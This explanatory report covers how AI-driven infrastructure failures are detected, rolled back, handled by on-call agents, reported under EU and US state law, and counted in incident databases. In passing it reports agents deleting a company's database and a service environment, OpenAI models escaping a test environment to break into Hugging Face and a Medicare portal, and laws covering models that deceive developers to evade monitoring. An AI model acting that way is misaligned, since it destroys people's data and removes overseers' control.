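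Wu studied only failures that the automatic checks had missed, in a system with one human operator, so the 70% is weak evidence about failures in general. But the study does show a limit of automatic checks, since most of the incidents involved a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would largely block 13 from recurring. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as a user would.

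### Staged rollout and rollback

A staged rollout is also a form of monitoring, because it lets an operator compare the new version with the old one while both are running. If the operator assigns users to the versions at random, a holiday or a busy afternoon affects both groups alike, so a difference between them probably comes from the new version.

Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the damage it can do before engineers notice a fault. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, a faulty update makes 2% of the requests it handles fail, and engineers take half an hour to notice. About 42,000 requests will fail in that time if every user has the update, but only about 420 will if 1% of users have it.

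This works best for obvious failures. To distinguish a 1% rate of bad answers from a 1.2% rate when neither is known in advance, the operator needs about 34,000 graded answers from each version. That is roughly four times as many in total as when the normal rate is known. A rollout that reaches everyone within a few hours may therefore finish before anyone can grade enough answers. An operator can also use shadow testing, which runs the new version on copies of live requests and discards its answers. This is safe for a chatbot, but an agent in a shadow test can't be allowed to issue a refund or delete a file, so engineers have to simulate the result.

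When a change has caused a failure, the quickest remedy is often a rollback, which restores the previous version. Engineers ended 15.2% of the severe incidents in Chen and colleagues' study with a rollback. Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by correcting code, because writing and testing a correction takes longer, whereas they can reverse a change before they understand what is wrong with it. A rollback also provides evidence about the cause. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the service does not recover, the change was probably not the only problem.

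Restoring the old software does not undo what the new software did. It will not reverse a payment or recover a deleted database, and a service overloaded by retries may stay down after the original fault is gone. An operator may also have to withdraw an agent's credentials to stop it, because going back to an earlier version leaves it with the same access.

### AI agents as first responders

Some companies now let AI agents investigate alerts before, or instead of, waking an engineer. The main argument for this is speed. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google argue in *AI in SRE* that people cannot review code or respond to failures fast enough when AI greatly increases the amount of new code. *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports that an engineer at Adobe needed five to eight minutes to find a faulty piece of content in the logs, while an agent retrieved the relevant logs in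 30 to 45 seconds. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that automatic repair of well-understood network faults was about 100 times faster than repair by people.

The most detailed evidence comes from Diviner, an agent system at Meta that has assisted with several thousand incidents. It produces a first useful hypothesis after a median of seven minutes and a final conclusion after about 15. Meta gives it more sensitive alerts than its engineers receive, so it can start before a problem is serious enough to call an engineer. This made its findings available a median of about half an hour earlier. A false alarm then uses computing time but doesn't wake anyone, although Ghosh and colleagues warn that agents can overload monitoring tools with queries.

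When engineers used Diviner, the time from detecting an incident to limiting its damage was about 52% shorter on teams that had given it their own diagnostic procedures, and at most about 10% shorter on teams that had not. These comparisons are observational, so the incidents with Diviner may have differed in other ways, such as how many staff were available. In a controlled comparison on past incidents, adding Meta's procedures and tools to a general Claude agent raised its score for finding the exact cause by 11 percentage points, to 30%.

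In live use, Diviner identified the exact cause in 45% of the cases that Meta could score and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. It did best on infrastructure and network faults, with 55% exact answers, and worst on faults from experiments and their rollout, with 25%. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, similarly reports that Claude is extremely good at reading logs but still has trouble distinguishing a cause from something that merely happened at the same time.

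An agent may also treat a failed search as proof that nothing was there. Ghosh and colleagues require Diviner to record a failed search differently from one that found nothing. People make this mistake too. Wu's 60-day failure lasted so long partly because the operating system had blocked the diagnostic tools, and their empty results looked normal.

Diviner investigates but leaves repairs to people, while other systems go further. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the agent, write in *Introducing Devin Oncall* (2026) that it handled half of one customer's incidents from start to finish and solved every problem in a benchmark of realistic faults. Nawaz Dhandala, who runs the monitoring company OneUptime, said on DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) that he would now let an agent respond first, though he would not have six months earlier.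 In his set-up, the agent writes a fix and then wakes an engineer to approve it. Co-host Darin Pope doubted that agents would be able to write and release fixes without a person in the next few years.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the main argument against letting agents make repairs. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, regards an on-call agent as a control system, like an aircraft's autopilot. Such a system must be complex to handle many different situations, but its complexity makes it harder for people to understand. He expects that agents will fix many incidents, but that one will eventually encounter a problem it cannot solve, try several repairs and make matters worse. The engineers who take over will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done, perhaps while it is still making changes.

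Boris Tane, whose proposal Hochstein was answering, expects an agent to call a person when it meets something new, but to do that the agent must recognise that it does not understand the problem. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database attempted a destructive repair without asking anyone. Hochstein's full scenario is still a prediction, but this case shows that its first step is realistic. A high benchmark score is only limited reassurance, because engineers choose the faults in a benchmark and Hochstein is worried about faults nobody has anticipated.

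An operator can reduce this risk while keeping much of the speed. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* describes a system that follows written procedures for known faults. People supervise each procedure until it has worked repeatedly, and then the system runs it alone. An agent could likewise have permission to reverse a recent update but not to delete data. Engineers would also need a switch that immediately stops the agent from making changes, and enough practice to finish the repair themselves.

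## Which failures must be reported, to whom and how fast?

An operator that notices a failure may have a legal duty to report it to a regulator. For infrastructure, that duty usually comes from rules for a particular sector, such as banking or cloud computing, which apply whether or not AI is involved. Laws specific to AI cover only severe harms, and the broadest of them, the European Union's AI Act, will probably produce few reports before December 2027.

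### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A provider is a company that develops an AI system or puts its own name on one. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as credit scoring or recruitment, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A bank's model for scoring loan applicants is therefore high-risk, but its fraud model normally is not, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

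Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan and, where relevant, examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The European Commission was originally due to impose a template for these plans by February 2026. It now has until September 2027 to publish guidance that includes one, and the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) notes that providers will not have to use the template.

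Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of the harms below. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident.

| Harm | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
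| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider must report sooner if it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. If the 15 days begin when a hospital becomes aware of an incident, and the hospital takes a week to tell its supplier, the supplier has only eight days left to report.

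The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately inform the Commission. If the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

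The word "irreversible" excludes most outages. A six-hour power cut may be serious, but it is not irreversible in the ordinary sense of the word, so the provider would have to report it only if it also caused one of the other harms, such as a death. The deadlines also do little about silent failures, because they do not start to run until somebody notices the failure.

### What the EU postponed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards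 were ready, but the European Parliament and the Council of member states insisted on fixed dates.

The regulation postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems, set their technical requirements and list the main obligations of the companies involved. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives. But they bind only the providers of high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk was postponed.

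Article 73 therefore probably has no practical effect before December 2027. A regulator could argue that the EU would not have left the article in force if it applied to nobody, but the regulator would then have to identify high-risk systems without the only provision that defines them. Article 72 has the further problem that it obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that do not apply yet.

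Many systems will remain exempt even after the new dates. The Act will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to Cuatrecasas, a company may also keep selling new units of an exempt model while the design stays the same. A bank could therefore use a credit model from 2026 for years, and no one would have to report its failures under the Act. The exemption will matter less for systems that developers redesign often.

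The Commission does not appear to have finalised its guidance on Article 73 by early December 2026 either. The Act required the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft announced in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) came out on 26 September. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that, under the draft, a provider would have to report an infringement of fundamental rights only if it was significant and on a large scale. One example is a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from certain regions.

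### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most powerful ones, are already submitting reports under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before it took effect. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026.

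The article gives no number of days, but a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets limits of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the inquiry also covers Anthropic, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

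They also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at all. Fischer and Presta point out that it caused no death, injury or other harm clearly within the definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance says cybersecurity breaches count, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

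OpenAI did not file a report on another event. In September, independent researchers revealed that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They also alleged that the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. If OpenAI's account is right, there was no serious incident to report, but the AI Office can't easily check a company's judgement about events it doesn't know about.

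### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
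2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in particular ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers must report to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

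New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. It defines reportable incidents essentially as California does but gives developers 72 hours to report them. An earlier version of the Act would have tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Illinois has since adopted a similar law, SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general are due within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging common model. Common definitions make it easier for companies to comply in several states, but an event that falls outside California's definition will generally fall outside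 the other two as well.

Fischer and Presta found that no escape by an AI agent had yet clearly met that definition, and that no federal law clearly required companies to report one. Without a legal deadline, companies decide for themselves how quickly to report. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the message to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A rule that allows an incomplete first report, as Article 73 does, would address that cause of delay.

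### Rules that apply with or without AI

Several older rules depend mainly on the effects of a failure, so they can apply to a failure that AI caused without mentioning AI.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major computer and network incidents | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
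| EU network-security directive (NIS2) | Cloud providers, energy companies, hospitals and others | Significant incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Designated operators in sectors such as energy and water | Significant disruption of essential services | 24 hours |
| US federal order on automated vehicles, as amended in 2025 | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes | 5 days for the most serious, monthly for others |
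| EU medical device rules | Manufacturers | Serious incidents, including some that could have caused harm | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |

Reports under the financial and network-security rules go to national authorities or to national teams that respond to computer security incidents. American crash reports go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and medical device reports to the medical regulators. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have also had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

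The AI Act leaves the reporting of most infrastructure failures to other EU laws. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under one of those laws, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman gives the example of an AI system that manages a power supply and discriminates against low-income areas. If the same system caused a blackout, the report would go to the energy sector's authority.

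This division spares companies from reporting the same event twice, and an energy regulator is more likely to understand a blackout than an AI regulator is. But it scatters reports of AI failures among many authorities. If companies must report how many customers lost power but not whether a model made the decision, nobody will later be able to count the AI cases.

### Three failures under these rules

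Applying all these rules to a large email outage and two of the earlier cases, as though the rules were already in force, makes the gaps easier to see.

Microsoft would probably have to report a large outage of Microsoft 365, its email and office service, under NIS2. The Commission's rules for cloud providers count an incident as significant if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if it is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. A bank would have to report under DORA if the outage disrupted its own critical services badly enough. The AI Act would require a report only if a high-risk AI system had contributed and the outage had caused one of the listed harms. The state laws would not apply to an ordinary loss of email.

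None of the rules would cover the Kiro case, in which Amazon's coding agent reportedly deleted the environment of a cost-tracking service in mainland China. A general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act, and nobody suffered serious harm as the Act defines it. The incident also fell far short of California's definition. If the same service had failed for 13 hours in Europe, NIS2 might have applied, depending on whether a regulator treated the cost tracker as a separate cloud service. Amazon would then have reported an outage, regardless of whether an agent or an engineer had caused it.

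The Waymo stoppage in San Francisco would also fall outside these rules. The federal order covers crashes, so Waymo would have had to report any collision that met the order's criteria, but not a car stopped at a dark traffic light, even one blocking an ambulance. Article 73 would not have applied even in Europe, because the AI Act leaves car safety almost entirely to separate vehicle laws. Waymo did give its stoppage figures to the California Public Utilities Commission about six weeks after the event. The commission licenses robotaxis, so it has a reason and the means to ask questions that a general incident law would not cover.

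Silent failures are even harder to catch. Claude's answers got worse for several weeks in 2025, but the service remained available and no injury is publicly known, so a rule based on downtime or physical harm would not have required a report. If a hospital or bank had used those answers and traced harm to patients or customers back to the model, it might have had to report that harm.

### What the report forms ask

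A report's value also depends on the questions in the form. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's template with those of the OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Only the Commission's template comes with a legal duty to report.

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, with a firm answer in the final report | Detailed categories from the start, including human error, misuse and overreliance | Detailed categories from the start |
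| Near misses | Not covered | Outside its definition of an incident | Covered |
| The AI system | Product identity, such as serial number and software version | How and where the system was in use, its autonomy and any other systems involved | Technical documents on the system, the model and its data |

The Kiro case shows why the questions about causes matter. If Amazon had to report only what went wrong, it could answer "misconfigured access controls", as it did in public, and leave out the agent's decision to delete the environment. The OECD's form has a question on whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and a separate category for human error, so Amazon could record both the excessive permissions and the agent's action. Amazon would still choose the answers, so the categories would not settle the dispute, but a regulator could see which question to pursue.

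Detailed categories are hard to choose between in the first hours of an incident, when the operator may not know the cause. Anthropic took more than a week to find one bug in Claude Code. An engineer who has to choose a category on the first day may guess, and the guess may stay in the record. The Commission's approach avoids this by asking for the definitive cause later, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance can produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. A form could combine the two approaches by asking for the effects immediately and the detailed causes in the final report.

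Even simple fields can be ambiguous. The Commission's template asks for an incident's end date but doesn't define when an incident ends. In the PocketOS case, it could be the day the cloud provider recovered the data or the day the last car-rental firm finished correcting its bookings.

### Should near misses count?

The main argument for reporting near misses is that they can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. Suppose a defect causes a failure once a month somewhere in an industry, and one in 30 of these failures harms someone. If operators report only the harmful failures, the regulator will wait 30 months on average for its first report. If they report every failure, the regulator will have ten reports after ten months, with a 71% chance that no one has been harmed yet ((29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.71).

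This benefit depends on operators noticing near misses and being willing to report them. If they report only one event in five, ten reports will take about 50 months to arrive, and the chance that nobody has been harmed by then falls to 18%. A regulator might act after two reports instead of ten, particularly if they describe the same fault in detail.

Sidhu and colleagues also describe an argument for reporting every incident, however minor. Some harms look insignificant individually but are severe in aggregate. For example, a benefits system that delays each payment by a day may never cause a serious incident, but it could leave thousands of people unable to pay their rent on time.

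The main objection to reporting near misses is the amount of work for companies and for the authorities that read the reports. The example above has 29 near misses for every harmful event, so an authority that receives 100 reports of harm a year would also receive 2,900 reports of near misses. Reviewing these at four hours each would take 11,600 hours, or about seven full-time jobs. Staff could reduce this to about 1,060 hours by screening each report for ten minutes and fully reviewing one in 20, but a quick screening can miss an important one. Companies would also have to investigate and write up each event, often using the same engineers who repair the faults.

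Near misses are also hard to define in software. Safeguards prevent errors all the time, for instance when a program retries a failed request and succeeds. If every such event counted, the reports would be worthless. A duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for near misses, since each one they found would create paperwork and might help someone sue them. According to act legal, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. Even so, a claimant may still be able to use the facts in a report.

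Other industries have dealt with some of these problems. EU medical device rules cover incidents that "might have led" to death or serious harm, and American manufacturers must report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. These examples show that near-miss reporting can work on a large scale. However, medical devices and aircraft change much less often than AI services, so a fault in one of them is more likely to still be there when a regulator has read the reports.

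SB 53 already requires developers to report when a model deceives them in a dangerous way, even if no harm has occurred. Legislators could extend this approach to infrastructure without including every near miss, for example by requiring a short report when severe harm was likely and only luck or outside intervention prevented it. This is close to the AI Incident Database's test for near harm. An agent that tried to delete a hospital's records would count if an engineer happened to notice in time, but not if its permissions blocked the command. Operators could report blocked attempts voluntarily and in confidence, since a sudden increase might also be a warning.

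## What do incident databases show, and are failures becoming more common?

More AI incidents are recorded every year, but AI use is growing too, so the records do not show whether systems fail more often per use. Where researchers have found figures for both incidents and use, as with driverless cars, harmful events became more numerous but rarer per use. For most AI-driven infrastructure, nobody has published the figures needed to calculate a rate.

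### How three databases gather cases

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, so the database's coverage depends heavily on what a small group reads.

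The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. As the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then handles the events that mention AI in four steps:

1. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
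2. The models label each article separately. If the articles mostly disagree with the event's label, the event takes the most common label among them.
3. Another model writes a summary and records details such as the type of harm.
4. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same event.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Investigations and lawsuits often bring an event back into the news months later, and that coverage is likely to create a separate entry.

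According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. Because the tracker gathers no cases of its own, it has the same gaps as the database, and its results do not independently confirm the database's trends.

### What the counts show

The AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures that Globaia quotes. Its editors have since added entries faster:

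| Period | New incident numbers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | about 60 |

These dates show when editors created the entries, not when the events happened. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, reports of faked election videos in Kosovo led him to work backwards through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, and they account for a good part of the increase over the previous three months.

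Most of the new entries also have little to do with infrastructure, so the total could double without any more failures at banks or power companies. Of the same 148 entries, 27 involve scams and 25 involve political fakes and influence operations. Only 11 concern AI agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse, and 18 concern robots, vehicles and other machines. Atherton counted seven failures of agents or workflow software among the 109 entries from February to April, including the PocketOS and Kiro cases.

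The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much longer. It held about 19,660 entries on 5 December 2026 and had grown by roughly 29 a day over the previous three weeks. When Mengesha and colleagues checked it in the spring, more than a third of the entries were hazards. Some hazards are only warnings or plans. Those from early December included an investor's warning about human extinction and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot.

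The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That is weak evidence of improvement, because the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits. In its tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the proportion involving fraud and manipulation rose. These trends have the same weakness. If robustness failures went from 30 of 100 incidents to 72 of 360, their share would fall from 30% to 20% even though their number had more than doubled.

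### Labels that change from case to case

On 19 July 2026, ChatGPT failed for users in several countries. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* includes the monitor's automatic explanation, which classifies the outage as an incident partly because it disrupted "critical infrastructure", although the entry mentions only a little over 250 complaints. Six days later, the monitor recorded an outage of both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* includes an automatic explanation that ChatGPT is not critical infrastructure and that the event is neither an incident nor a hazard. The monitor still lists the event, even though the explanation then contradicts itself, repeats one sentence dozens of times and breaks off without a verdict.

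The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* classifies a shorter Claude outage differently again. It labels the outage an incident, while accepting that Claude is not critical infrastructure and finding no other significant harm. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude all three events as routine downtime.

The OECD monitor is also inconsistent about near misses and causes. In December 2026 it labelled a romance scam in Taiwan an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped the victim from losing any money, which makes it a hazard under the OECD's own definition. In November it classed a Microsoft outage as an AI incident because the AI assistant Copilot had stopped working along with email and Teams, even though its explanation includes Microsoft's denial that AI caused the failure. An analyst who relied on the label would count an outage that affected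 an AI product as one that AI had caused.

Some events appear twice. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) and *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) both seem to describe the overlapping failures of 3 September 2026, although one summary gives the date as 3 June 2024.

Human experts also disagree about labels. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently classified ten incidents. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU AI Act. Eight language models also rated the risk level of the same incidents, and four agreed with the reviewers' final verdict less than chance would predict.

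With clearer instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on every measure. But the researchers had used Opus 4.6 to review the models' reasoning about the same ten incidents and propose the clarifications, so the result may not carry over to other incidents. They plan to keep a separate set of incidents for later checks.

### What the databases miss

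An incident has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and record the incident. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. If 70% of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only about 12% would pass all six (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12).

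Sudden, dramatic failures that affect English-speaking consumers are the most likely to reach incident databases. A robotaxi crash has witnesses, a police report and a company that reporters can name. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, no journalist investigates, and the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

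Silent failures often go undetected or are detected only years later. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and did not send urgent warnings to millions of people. The AI Incident Database added the case more than three years later, between May and July 2026.

Many other failures are known only inside the companies where they happened. The public learned about the Kiro outage because employees talked to a newspaper, and about OpenAI's agents at RubyGems because independent researchers investigated. Nobody knows how many similar events have gone unreported.

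More research can fill some of the gaps, as Atherton's searches in Kosovo and the rest of the Balkans show. These searches also make the annual totals harder to compare, because more thorough searching will find more incidents even if the number occurring hasn't changed.

### Why a raw count cannot answer the question

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

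Suppose that recorded incidents double from 100 to 200 in a year, while use triples from 10 million tasks to 30 million. If the database captures the same share of incidents in both years, the failure rate has fallen by a third. But the conclusion changes if that share changes:

| Share of incidents recorded | Actual incidents | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both years | 500, then 1,000 | 50, then 33 |
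| 20%, then 40% | 500, then 500 | 50, then 17 |
| 20%, then 10% | 500, then 2,000 | 50, then 67 |

The last row could describe an industry in which failures have become too familiar to make the news. The failure rate would have risen if the share of failures recorded had fallen by more than a third, from 20% to below about 13%.

Driverless cars in the United States come close to this example, with the advantage that companies must report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, about 1.9 times as many. They estimated that the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, about 3.3 times as far, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to just under 5.5. The 2025 distance is partly extrapolated from Waymo's announcements, and changes to the federal reporting order that year may have affected the crash count, but an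 error from either source would have to be large to reverse the result.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general method. An analyst starts with a monitoring question with four parts, abbreviated SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" The analyst therefore has to choose a definition before looking at the numbers.

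The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers, depending on the evidence:

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports to a regulator |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | User numbers multiplied by a rate from a survey |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Specialists estimate how often attacks succeed |
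| 4 | Abstain | Experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

We can be only as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases give only a minimum for the harm, since there must be at least as many cases as the real ones on record.

Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use. Its direction and that of exposure place the question in one of four classes, or in none:

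| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A question is unclassifiable if the analyst cannot establish either direction. An "escalating" classification calls for urgent action, and a "concentrating" one calls for protecting the smaller group that now faces a higher risk. "Mitigating" can sound too reassuring, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than harm per use falls. Driverless cars are classified as mitigating, although their crashes nearly doubled.

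### Chatbots and self-harm

In the method's main case study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations a year involve an American user discussing suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraging them or failing to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so the estimates are Tier 2.

The estimate starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, about 18% of whom are American, and adds American users of other chatbots based on web traffic. This gives about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate holds for every chatbot, Americans had about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

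For the harm, the researchers used OpenAI's tests of its own models. They estimated that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The results were:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm: conversations with an undesirable reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
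| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

They classified the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. To measure that confidence, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within those margins. They calculated how often harm per use fell and how often it rose, and treated only the difference between the two shares as classifiable. The final weights were 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

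These weights depend on margins the analyst chooses by judgement. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three instead of two, the same calculation would give about 39% for mitigating and 49% for unclassifiable.

The two estimates are also linked, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of undesirable replies. An error in the number of conversations would therefore largely cancel out in the figure for harm per conversation, so the finding that this figure fell rests mainly on OpenAI's tests. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so the true number of bad replies may be well below 4 million. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace.

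After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, the researchers found one individual case in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. A simple database search would have suggested a much steeper rise, from eight matching entries to 77.

### Applying the method to infrastructure

Infrastructure monitoring might count how many of the changes AI agents make to companies' live systems each year cause permanent data loss or an outage of more than an hour. That would require several kinds of data that are not public.

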